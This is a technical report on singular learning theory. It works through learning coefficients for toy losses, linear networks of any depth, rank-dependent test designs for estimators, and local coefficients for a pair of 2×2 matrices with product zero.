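# Linear networks, polynomial regression and autoencoders as tests of singular learning theory

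## What the learning coefficient measures and why exact values are rare

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, whose complexity does not depend on the number of parameters in the usual way. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s on, using algebraic geometry. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, plays the role that the parameter count has in classical statistics. A classical model with p parameters has λ = p/2. For a neural network, λ is usually smaller, but its exact value is unknown in most cases.

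Researchers therefore estimate λ by sampling. They can't check the estimate for a large network against a known value, so they test the theory and its estimators on small families of models for which they can derive an answer, or at least a prediction, mathematically. Three such families are polynomial regression, linear networks and low-rank autoencoders.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means, roughly, that a small step away from the true parameter in any direction worsens the fit in proportion to the square of the step's length. A model that fails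 either condition is singular.

The online exercise set *Singular learning theory* uses a pair of models to show that changing the parameterization can make a regular model singular. The regular model is the normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean μ. Its excess loss, meaning how much worse a parameter fits on average than the best one, is (μ − μ₀)²/2 when the true mean is μ₀. The second model has mean μ³ instead. It contains the same distributions as the first, and different parameters still give different distributions. But if the true mean is 0, the excess loss is μ⁶/2, which is flatter near its minimum because it has no quadratic term. The Fisher information is 9μ⁴, which vanishes at zero, so the model is singular (the exercises leave this working to the reader).

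Neural networks are mostly singular because many parameter settings compute the same function. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, replacing them with G⁻¹W₁ and W₂G leaves its function unchanged, for any invertible matrix G of the right size. Watanabe's rule of thumb is that a model with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular. His examples include normal mixtures, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models.

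### The volume law

The learning coefficient describes how fast the supply of good parameters runs out as the standard for "good" rises. Fix an allowance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of all parameters whose excess loss is below ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the law that Watanabe found for this volume as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

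Here c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so each halving of the tolerated error adds λ bits to the number needed to specify a parameter. A low λ means nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. The regular normal model above has λ = 1/2, and its cubed version, with true mean 0, has λ = 1/6.

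With two parameters, one can do the whole calculation by hand. This example uses the square where w₁ and w₂ both run from −1 to 1.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. For every regular model with two parameters, the corresponding region is approximately an ellipse when ε is small.

The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes. When |w₂| is below √ε, the loss is below ε for every w₁ in the square, which gives a strip of area 4√ε. For larger |w₂|, the range of w₁ that keeps the loss below ε has width proportional to √ε/|w₂|, and integrating 1/|w₂| produces a logarithm. The total area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this loss as a first example of a singular loss. The exponent is 1/2, where counting parameters would give 1, and the logarithm makes m = 2.

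The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along the same two axes but rises more slowly from one of them. The same integration gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The areas in the table were calculated for this report.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.0041 |
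| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.0796 |

All three losses have two parameters, yet at ε = 10⁻⁴ the region allowed by w₁²w₂⁴ has about 2,400 times the area of the disc. Fitting a plain power law to the last two columns gives exponents of 1.00, 0.43 and 0.245. The value 0.43 is well below 1/2 because the logarithmic factor still affects the fit, even at ε = 10⁻⁸. Measured exponents can differ from the theoretical ones in this way because the law holds in the limit ε → 0, while every measurement uses a nonzero ε.

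### Free energy, and why a low λ attracts the posterior

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability density over the parameters, and reweights it by how well each parameter predicts the n samples. The result is the posterior. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the whole sample when one averages over the prior. Watanabe's main theorem expands it for large n:

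F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

The term n L_n(w₀) is the loss on the sample at a best parameter w₀. The term λ log n is the extra loss from not knowing w₀ in advance. It arises because n samples cannot distinguish parameters whose excess loss is below about 1/n, so the average over the prior includes a factor of about V(1/n), the volume of those parameters. By the volume law, minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The term R_n is random, and its distribution converges as n grows. For a regular model, λ = p/2 and m = 1, and the expansion reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978.

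The log log n term is negligible when λ is large, but it matters when λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In that case, at n = 10,000, the λ term is 4.6 and the multiplicity term subtracts 2.2 from it (own calculation).

Suppose two regions of parameter space, A and B, each contain a perfect fit. The posterior weight of A relative to B is exp(F_B − F_A). The loss terms cancel, leaving n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A, up to a constant factor and powers of log n. If A has λ = 1/4 and B has λ = 1, then n = 10,000 samples shift the odds towards A by a factor of about a thousand. A has more parameters that fit almost perfectly, so its share of the posterior grows with n, even though its best fit is no better than B's.

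If the losses differ, the region with the lower loss eventually holds more of the posterior, because n grows faster than log n, but this can take a lot of data. A region whose loss is worse by 0.001 per sample but whose λ is lower by 10 keeps the larger share until n is about 117,000, ignoring constants (own calculation). Levine adds that when the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected generalisation error of the Bayesian average is λ/n to leading order. These results describe the posterior and don't directly apply to gradient descent.

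### The whole parameter space or one optimum

The volume law gives the learning coefficient when applied to the whole parameter space, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) when applied to a small ball around one chosen optimum w*. Training produces one particular set of weights, and Lau and colleagues introduced the LLC to measure how degenerate those weights are. The learning coefficient is the minimum of the LLC over all global optima.

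The loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows how the LLC at a point can differ from the learning coefficient. The loss is zero everywhere on both axes. Near a point on the axis w₁ = 0, away from the origin, w₂⁴ hardly varies, so the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. Near a point on the axis w₂ = 0, away from the origin, the loss behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. The learning coefficient is the smallest LLC, which is 1/4. Someone who sampled around a point on the axis w₁ = 0, away from the origin, would find 1/2, which is the correct LLC there but twice the learning coefficient.

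The ball has to be small enough. A ball of radius 0.2 around (0, 0.1) includes the origin and part of the other axis, and its volume exponent is 1/4 even though the LLC at its centre is 1/2. To rule this out when they derive the local version of the free-energy formula, Lau and colleagues assume that w* is at least as degenerate as every equally good point in the ball.

### Why so few values are known

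The learning coefficient λ is easy to read off when the excess loss is a product of even powers of single coordinates. Each factor with exponent 2s gives the candidate value 1/(2s). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. For w₁²w₂², both candidates are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

The loss w₁² + w₂² is not such a product, but substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² can be ignored because it is never zero. The substitution also scales areas by a factor of |u|. When this scaling factor contains the coordinate to the power t, the candidate becomes (t + 1)/(2s). Here it is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the value from the disc. Watanabe uses the same substitution in p dimensions to prove that a regular model has λ = p/2.

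A collection of such substitutions that turns the loss into a product near every optimum is a resolution of singularities. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that one always exists, but knowing that it exists is not enough to find the substitutions. Watanabe works out a case with three parameters, a tiny neural network with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. It takes four overlapping coordinate systems. Two give the candidate 1 and two give 3/4, so λ is the smaller value, 3/4, which is half that of a regular model with three parameters. Nobody can do this for a network with thousands of weights unless it has some special structure to exploit. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call the explicit computation notoriously difficult and generally impractical. λ also depends on the distribution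 that generated the data, so finding it for one architecture means solving a series of problems.

Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, but most of their results concern the complex version. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) gives examples in which the real threshold lacks properties of its complex counterpart, such as lower semicontinuity. Conventions also differ, so a value copied from the literature can be off by a factor of two. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), for example, halves the threshold it defines to get the LLC.

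The list of solved cases is therefore short. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues name mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines and Bayesian networks, each of which needed its own analysis. Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula added linear networks of any depth, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) studies another classical model. For other models, often only a bound is available. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) finds workable coordinates on only part of the neighbourhood of an optimum. Since λ is a minimum, leaving points out can never make the result too small, so the paper obtains an upper bound.

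Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues present what they believe is the first algorithm that computes the local coefficient exactly for every polynomial in two variables. The method handles only two parameters, and they run it on small networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with all entries built from two parameters. When the activation function squares its input, λ falls from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five. When it cubes its input, the five-layer computation did not finish within an hour.

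### What the three families can test

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, applies the same procedure to three families to see how the estimated LLC grows as the task gets harder. An earlier study had found that the estimate grows linearly with the modulus in networks trained on modular addition.

Polynomial regression serves as a control because it is a regular model. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients give different functions, so λ should be (k + 1)/2. Since there is no singular geometry to work out, a wrong estimate probably comes from the estimator or from how the experiment uses it.

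The linear networks multiply a vector of 100 numbers by an r × 100 matrix and then by a 100 × r matrix, with r ranging from 1 to 100. They are singular because inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between the two matrices leaves the output unchanged, but their λ is known exactly. This makes them useful tests, because an estimator that only counted parameters would get λ wrong by an amount we can calculate.

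The autoencoders pass their input through a narrow middle layer and are trained to reproduce it as output. Lakkapragada feeds them vectors of 100 numbers that all lie in a subspace of dimension r, and uses ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. This family therefore adds both a restricted data distribution and a nonlinearity. Because λ is not known for these networks, a test can check whether the estimate grows sensibly with r, but it cannot establish that any single estimate is right. Lau and colleagues accept the same limit for their image-recognition networks, comparing estimates with one another and making no claim about the absolute values.

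Even where λ is known, a test can compare three quantities, any two of which can differ. The first is the exact λ, a property of the loss in the limit ε → 0. The second is the ideal estimator at finite n, the value of Lau and colleagues' formula when evaluated without error. The formula averages the excess loss on the sample over a flattened posterior that stays close to w*, then multiplies the average by n/log n. The third is the sampler's output, the estimate a computer gets by approximating this average with noisy gradient steps.

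Even when computed without error, the ideal estimator can differ from the exact λ. Watanabe's analysis of the unlocalised version includes a random error that shrinks only as 1/√(log n). For his three-parameter network with λ = 3/4, the standard deviation of this error could be as large as 0.20 at n = 10,000 and 0.14 at n = 100 million (own calculation from his bound). Terms of constant size add to this error. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) points out that the standard approximations to the free energy have an error that does not vanish as n grows. An error of 1 in the free energy shifts an estimate of λ by 0.11 at n = 10,000.

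A nearby singularity can distort an estimate of λ more than either. Suppose the true parameter in the normal model with mean μ³ is μ = 0.1 instead of 0. The exact λ is then 1/2, as for any regular point. But the excess loss at μ = 0 is only 0.0000005, so until n reaches the millions, 0.1 is hard to distinguish from 0 and the ideal estimator stays near 1/6 (own calculation). In the exercise set, readers plot this effect.

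The step size, the length of the run and the strength of the pull towards w* can all make the sampler's output differ from the ideal estimator. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared sampler output with their exact values and found it too low in every case that ran, by 9.7% for one layer and by 75.2% for five layers with the squaring activation. They used the same settings throughout and compared the sampler only with the exact λ, so their results cannot show how much of the shortfall better settings would remove and how much comes from the ideal estimator. Close agreement with the exact λ would not show that both the estimator and the sampler are accurate either, since two errors of opposite sign can cancel. Where nobody has derived the exact λ, experimenters have to compare the sampler's output with a prediction, which may be wrong.

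## The exact learning coefficient of linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by a chain of weight matrices with no activation functions in between, so it computes a single linear map, the product W of those matrices. If no layer is too narrow, adding matrices doesn't change which maps the network can compute, only how the parameters describe them. Changing the parameterization is enough to change λ, and for linear networks mathematicians know exactly by how much. Lau and colleagues call linear networks the most realistic setting in which theoretical learning coefficients are available.

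In the regression task, an input x of d numbers produces the output Bx plus Gaussian noise, where B is a fixed d × d matrix that the network has to recover. The true rank r is the rank of B, the number of independent directions its outputs can take. With noise of variance 1, the excess loss is half the average squared length of (W − B)x. If the inputs vary in every direction, this average lies between two positive multiples of ‖W − B‖², the sum of the squared entries of W − B. Constant factors don't affect the exponent in the volume law, so λ depends only on how ‖W − B‖² rises as the weights move away from a perfect fit.

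A network with one weight matrix is ordinary linear regression, and its loss has a single non-degenerate minimum (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). The model is regular with d² parameters, so λ = d²/2, or 5000 when d = 100. This value is also an upper bound on λ for deeper networks with the same inputs and outputs, because W = B is a set of d² equations, which can constrain at most d² directions.

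### Two matrices with no spare hidden width

Let the first matrix W₁ be r × d and the second, W₂, be d × r, so that the hidden width H equals the true rank. The network has 2dr parameters. W₂W₁ = (W₂G)(G⁻¹W₁) for any invertible r × r matrix G, which has r² free entries, and different choices of G give different weights. Any two ways of writing a rank-r matrix as such a product differ by some G, so the perfect fits form an r²-dimensional surface.

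The remaining 2dr − r² directions all change the product, and the loss rises quadratically along each of them. A quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, as in a regular model, and a flat direction adds nothing. So

λ = r(2d − r)/2, with m = 1.

Counting the numbers needed to specify a d × d matrix of rank r gives the same result. Its r independent columns take dr numbers, and each of the other d − r columns is a combination of those r columns, which takes r coefficients. The total is r(2d − r). A network with H = r is in effect a regular model with redundant coordinates. For d = 100 and r = 50, it has 10,000 parameters, and λ is 3750, whereas half the parameter count is 5000.

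The argument also works when the input and output widths differ. *Learning under Singularity* (2024), which proposes a criterion for choosing between singular models, includes an example with three inputs, four outputs and H = r = 3. The network has 9 + 12 = 21 parameters and 9 symmetry directions, which leaves 12 directions, so λ = 12/2 = 6. The paper obtains the same value from the published formula.

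### A hidden layer wider than the true rank

When H exceeds r, the perfect fits no longer form one smooth surface. In the extreme case B = 0, for example, a perfect fit requires W₂W₁ = 0, which holds when W₁ = 0, when W₂ = 0, or when both matrices are nonzero and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero.

Suppose W₁ has rank j. Among H × d matrices, having rank j takes (H − j)(d − j) conditions. W₂ must then send the j-dimensional set of outputs of W₁ to zero, which takes another jd conditions. The codimension of this family of solutions is the sum,

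(H − j)(d − j) + jd = dH − j(H − j).

The codimension is smallest when j is as close as possible to H/2, where it equals dH − ⌊H²/4⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down). In this largest family of solutions, W₁ outputs to half of the hidden layer and W₂ takes input only from the other half.

Half the smallest codimension is always an upper bound on λ, but λ can be smaller because the loss can rise more slowly than quadratically, especially where families of solutions cross. Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found the exact λ and m for every combination of input width d₀, output width d₂, hidden width and true rank r. Reduced-rank regression is the statisticians' name for a linear network with two weight matrices. The result has the following cases, all for r no larger than any of the widths.

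| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| d₀ + d₂ < H + r | d₀d₂/2 | 1 |
| d₀ + H < d₂ + r | (d₀H − Hr + d₂r)/2 | 1 |
| d₂ + H < d₀ + r | (d₂H − Hr + d₀r)/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and d₀ + d₂ + H + r is even | [2(H + r)(d₀ + d₂) + 2d₀d₂ − (H + r)² − d₀² − d₂²]/8 | 1 |
| None of these, and d₀ + d₂ + H + r is odd | The same plus 1/8 | 2 |

In each of the first three rows, subtracting r from all three widths leaves one larger than the sum of the other two. In the first row, the hidden layer has this largest width, and λ is d₀d₂/2, the value for a single d₀ × d₂ matrix. Widening the hidden layer further does not change λ. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recalculates λ for particular widths and ranks to check its own method, and its results agree with the 2005 values.

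For equal input and output widths, d₀ = d₂ = d, the second and third conditions both become H < r, which the assumption on r excludes. As long as H + r is at most 2d, the table reduces to

λ = [4d(H + r) − (H + r)²]/8, plus 1/8 when H + r is odd.

*Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) needs this case for a model built on graph attention and writes λ as a sum of two parts:

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(H − r) − ⌊(H − r)²/4⌋]/2

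The first part is the value for a network with no spare width. The second is the value for B = 0 with every width reduced by r. Near a suitable optimum, r hidden directions represent the true map, and the weights for the other H − r must multiply to zero. The result for B = 0 therefore extends to every rank.

The extra 1/8 and the multiplicity of 2 both arise when H − r is odd, because the spare hidden directions can't split evenly. Two splits are then equally good, and the two families of solutions cross. The smallest example has d = H = 1 and r = 0. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero on the two coordinate axes. The formula gives λ = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 and m = 2, which agrees with the direct area calculation for that loss.

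When H = r, every perfect fit has the same LLC. When H > r, the LLC varies between perfect fits, so a trained network can have a larger LLC than the formula gives.

### Any number of layers

In 2024 Aoyagi extended the result to linear networks of any depth. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the theorem, and Hitchcock and Hoogland give it in a more modern notation. Let d₀, d₁, …, d_N be the widths from input to output, and subtract the true rank from each to get the reduced widths Δᵢ = dᵢ − r. The theorem uses only some of the layers. Call the number of chosen layers ℓ + 1 and the sum of their reduced widths S. The choice has to satisfy three conditions:

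1. Every chosen reduced width is smaller than every one left out.
2. S is at least ℓ times each chosen reduced width.
3. S is less than ℓ times each reduced width left out.

To find the right set, one sorts the reduced widths, starts with the two smallest, and keeps adding the next smallest as long as it is no larger than S/ℓ, updating S and ℓ after each addition. A monotonicity result in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) guarantees that once a layer fails this test, all wider layers fail too.

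Next, let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the remainder when ℓ divides S, except that it equals ℓ instead of 0 when the division is exact. Then

λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − (sum of the chosen Δᵢ²)/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

The first term is the contribution from fitting a map of rank r. The remaining terms add up to the learning coefficient of a network with the reduced widths whose target is the zero map. The last term is a rounding correction of at most ℓ/16.

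For example, a network with widths 12, 7, 9, 30 and 10 and a true rank of 3 has reduced widths of 9, 4, 6, 27 and 7, or 4, 6, 7, 9 and 27 in increasing order (own calculation).

- The two smallest, 4 and 6, give S = 10 and ℓ = 1. The next is 7, which is below 10, so it joins.
- Now S = 17 and ℓ = 2, and the limit is 8.5. The next is 9, so the procedure stops.

The chosen layers have widths 7, 9 and 10. Dividing 17 by 2 leaves a remainder of a = 1. The first term is 3 × (12 + 10 − 3)/2 = 28.5, and the others are 289/8 = 36.125, −(16 + 36 + 49)/4 = −25.25 and 1/8. They add up to λ = 39.5, and m = 2. The network has 717 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 358.5. Widening the 30-unit layer to 300 units raises the parameter count to 5,847 but leaves λ at 39.5, because that layer is not one of the chosen layers.

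Two printed versions of the theorem contain errors that matter when programming it. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's statement, the third condition compares S only with the largest reduced width left out, whereas Aoyagi's compares it with every reduced width left out. For reduced widths 4, 5, 6 and 100 and r = 0, the looser condition accepts both {4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, which give λ = 10 and λ = 9 respectively, while Aoyagi's accepts only the second set (own calculation). This error doesn't affect Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments, in which all widths are equal and no layer is left out. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula for the multiplicity omits the final + 1, so it gives 0 whenever ℓ divides S, although a multiplicity is at least 1.

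Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi started their project because they found Aoyagi's formula complicated and wanted to understand it. They calculated the codimension of the set of perfect fits by a separate route and compared it with her λ. The two agree for every linear network, up to a factor of two:

λ = (codimension of the set of perfect fits)/2

The counting argument for two matrices therefore gives the exact answer at any depth, if one counts the largest family of solutions. For other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, for example, is zero on two lines, which have codimension 1 in the plane, but its λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call linear networks "mildly singular" because their λ equals half the codimension, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that such networks don't show the full range of degeneracy that learning machines can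 have. Linear networks test an estimator on losses with many flat directions, but not on losses whose λ is below half the codimension.

Their calculation also shows that λ hardly depends on the order of the widths. With r = 0, networks of widths 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 2 have 10 and 12 parameters, but in both the set of solutions has codimension 4, so λ = 2. When r is above zero, reordering the hidden layers still doesn't change λ, and exchanging a hidden width with an outer one changes only the term r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found this surprising, since reordering changes both the dimension of the parameter space and the number of families of solutions. They know of no proof by elementary algebra.

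### The effect of depth

Equal widths make the role of depth easiest to see. If all N + 1 widths are d and r = 0, the procedure chooses every layer, so ℓ = N and S = (N + 1)d. When N divides d, the rounding correction vanishes, and

λ = (N + 1)²d²/(4N) − (N + 1)d²/4 = d²(N + 1)/(4N).

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's codimension formula offers an interpretation of this result. For the product to be zero, the matrices together must remove all d dimensions of the input. Suppose matrix i removes eᵢ of them, so that the eᵢ add up to d. A d × d matrix that removes eᵢ dimensions satisfies eᵢ² conditions. Each matrix must also remove only dimensions that the earlier matrices left, which adds eᵢeⱼ conditions for each pair of matrices. The total codimension is (d² + e₁² + … + e_N²)/2, which is smallest when the eᵢ are as equal as possible.

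With d = 100, a single matrix must eliminate all 100 dimensions, which takes 10,000 conditions. Ten matrices can eliminate 10 dimensions each, which takes 10 × 100 conditions for the individual matrices and 45 × 100 for the pairs of matrices, or 5,500 in total. The table lists values calculated from the theorem for d = 100 and r = 0.

| Weight matrices N | Parameters | λ | λ as a share of half the parameter count |
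|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5000 | 100% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3750 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 40,000 | 3125 | 15.6% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2750 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2525 | 0.5% |

As N increases, the parameter count Nd² grows, while λ falls until N = d. At that depth each matrix removes one dimension, so the removal cannot be divided among more matrices. For all N ≥ d, λ = d(d + 1)/4.

The multiplicity keeps growing with depth. When N exceeds d, it is d(N − d) + 1, or 10,001 for d = 100 and N = 200. With n = 10,000 samples, the λ log n term then adds about 23,300 to the free energy and the log log n term subtracts about 22,200 (own calculation). In a network much deeper than it is wide, the two terms nearly cancel at realistic sample sizes even though λ is large, so λ alone is a poor guide to the free energy.

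Depth matters less when the true map has a higher rank. With equal widths, λ equals r(2d − r)/2 plus the value of λ for a network of width d − r whose true map is zero. Only the second term depends on N, and it is zero at r = d, so a full-rank map gives λ = d²/2 at every depth. Aoyagi notes that if any layer has width exactly r, then λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2, regardless of the depth or the other hidden widths.

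### How λ grows with the true rank

An experimenter can make the task harder by raising the true rank r. There are two natural ways to do this, and the learning coefficient grows differently in each. The first sets the hidden width equal to the rank (H = r), so the network grows with the task. Lakkapragada's linear networks follow this design. The second keeps the network fixed, for example at H = 100, and changes only the data. The values below are calculated from the theorem for d = 100.

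| True rank r | λ with N = 2, H = r | λ with N = 2, H = 100 | λ with N = 10, all widths 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3750 | 2750 |
| 25 | 2187.5 | 4297 | 3735 |
| 50 | 3750 | 4687.5 | 4437.5 |
| 75 | 4687.5 | 4922 | 4860 |
| 100 | 5000 | 5000 | 5000 |

When H is set equal to r, λ ranges from 0 (an empty hidden layer) to 5000. When H is fixed at 100, λ ranges from 3750 to 5000, a quarter of that range. An estimate of 3750 could therefore come from a map of rank 50 in the first design or from the zero map in the second.

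Both curves flatten as r approaches d. With H = r, λ falls short of d²/2 by (d − r)²/2. With H = d, it falls short by (d − r)²/8, a quarter as much, apart from the 1/8 for odd H + r. In the tied design, the first unit of rank adds 99.5 to λ and the last adds 0.5. Doubling the rank from 10 to 20 multiplies λ by 1.89, but doubling it from 50 to 100 multiplies it by only 1.33. Whether measured growth looks linear therefore depends on which ranks the experimenter includes, and the theory predicts that growth slows at high rank.

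The designs also differ in how well they expose an estimator that only counts parameters. In the tied design (H = r), half the parameter count is dr, and λ is smaller by the fraction r/(2d). This gap is 0.5% at rank 1, 5% at rank 10, 25% at rank 50 and 50% at rank 100, so low-rank results can't distinguish the theory from parameter counting. In the fixed design (H = 100), half the parameter count is 10,000 at every rank, at least twice the exact λ. The fixed design is therefore the better test of λ's absolute value, but λ changes more with rank in the tied design.

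### Conditions for the exact values

The theorem assumes that the true map is linear and that the network can represent it (the realisable case), so no layer may be narrower than the true rank. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) reports experiments with six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and hidden widths from 1 to 6. It lists no theoretical values for widths 1 and 2, because those networks cannot represent the true map. For widths 3 to 6, the 2005 formula gives λ = 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, while half the parameter count is 18, 24, 30 and 36 (own calculation).

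The formula uses the exact rank of B, however small some of B's effects are. Drton and Plummer (2013) stress in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* that λ is not a continuous function of the true distribution. In a network with two matrices and all widths 100, the zero map has λ = 3750, but the map that multiplies every input by 0.001 has λ = 5000. The nearby singularity can distort an estimate of λ, as in the normal model with mean μ³. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the expected difference in log-likelihood between the two maps doesn't reach 1 until n is 20,000 (own calculation), and an estimate from fewer samples should be closer to 3750 than to 5000. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a B whose nonzero singular values (the factors by which it stretches its independent input directions) are all well above the noise.

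Drton and Plummer address a related problem in choosing between models. Deciding which rank fits best requires λ, but λ depends on the true rank r, which is unknown for real data. They resolve this circularity by averaging over the possible ranks in a way that depends on the data. The problem doesn't arise in tests on generated data, where the experimenter sets r.

*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* also assumes that the components of the input are independent, but the argument holds whenever the inputs have a full-rank covariance matrix, meaning that they vary in every direction. If the inputs span only a subspace of dimension s, the part of the first matrix that acts outside the subspace has no effect on the loss, and the input width in the formula becomes s. For d = 100, H = r = 50 and inputs in a subspace of dimension 50, λ drops from 3750 to 2500, provided B still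 has rank 50 on the subspace (own calculation). The autoencoder experiments restrict the inputs in this way.

Many networks add a bias vector after each multiplication, which changes λ only slightly. In a linear network, these vectors combine into a single shift of the output, and Aoyagi proves that they raise λ by half the output width, or 50 for a network with 100 outputs.

Aoyagi's last assumption is that the prior is smooth, positive at the optimum and zero outside a bounded region. The bound is necessary because the set of perfect fits is unbounded in any linear network with more than one matrix, since scaling up one matrix and scaling down the next leaves the product unchanged. The prior's shape within the region doesn't affect λ, because near an optimum where the prior is positive, its density lies between two positive constants and so changes the volume of good parameters by at most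 a constant factor. A prior that vanishes at the optimum does change λ. For the one-parameter loss w², a prior proportional to w² near zero raises λ from 1/2 to 3/2 (own calculation). Drton and Plummer note that when a prior vanishes at a model's singularities, λ can exceed half the parameter count, which is otherwise its upper limit.

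## How the coefficient differs between equally good weights

Aoyagi's theorem gives only the smallest LLC among the perfect fits of a linear network. When the hidden layers are wider than the true rank, the perfect fits can form several surfaces of different dimensions, and the LLC at a point depends on which of these surfaces pass through it.

### Two 2 × 2 matrices with product zero

A network that multiplies a vector of two numbers by a 2 × 2 weight matrix B and then by a 2 × 2 weight matrix A has eight parameters. If the true map is zero, every pair with AB = 0 fits perfectly. *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) opens with this case and gives three reasons why the product can be zero. A can be zero, B can be zero, or both can have rank one, with B sending every input into the single direction that A maps to zero.

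Setting either A or B to zero takes four conditions, one for each entry, so both surfaces have codimension 4. A pair of rank-one matrices needs only three conditions: the determinant of A is zero, the determinant of B is zero, and the outputs of B lie on the line that A maps to zero. Koncki and Rimányi call this rank-one surface the "main reason" for AB = 0 because it has the smallest codimension, and therefore the highest dimension.

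Suppose first that A = 0 and B is invertible. B stays invertible after any small change, so near this point the loss ‖AB‖² lies between two positive multiples of ‖A‖². Since ‖A‖² is a sum of four squares, the LLC is 4/2 = 2.

Small changes dA and dB change the product AB by (dA)B + A(dB) to first order. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) gives this formula for any number of matrices. At a rank-one pair with AB = 0, these first-order changes span three of the four dimensions of the space of 2 × 2 matrices. The loss therefore rises quadratically in three directions, which equals the codimension, so the LLC is 3/2. Aoyagi's theorem gives the same learning coefficient.

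The surfaces meet where A = 0 and B has rank one. After a change of basis, B is close to a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, where s is near zero. If a₁ and a₂ are the columns of A, the loss behaves like |a₁|² + s²|a₂|². The first term is a sum of two squares and contributes 1. In the second term, s gives 1/2 and the two entries of a₂ give 1, so the term contributes the smaller value, 1/2. The total is 3/2, which is also the coefficient on the larger of the two surfaces.

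At A = B = 0 the loss has no quadratic terms. Every ball around this point contains rank-one pairs, so the LLC there cannot exceed theirs. No perfect fit has an LLC below 3/2. The table covers every combination of ranks that allows AB = 0 (own calculation).

| Rank of A | Rank of B | Surfaces through the point | Directions with quadratic rise | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A = 0 | 4 | 2 |
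| 2 | 0 | B = 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Rank-one pairs | 3 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 1 | A = 0 and rank-one pairs | 2 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | B = 0 and rank-one pairs | 2 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | All three | 0 | 3/2 |

The local learning coefficient (LLC) equals half the number of directions in which the loss grows quadratically only at points where a single surface of equally good weights passes through. At A = B = 0, calculating the LLC from the curvature of the loss would give 0, but the correct value is 3/2.

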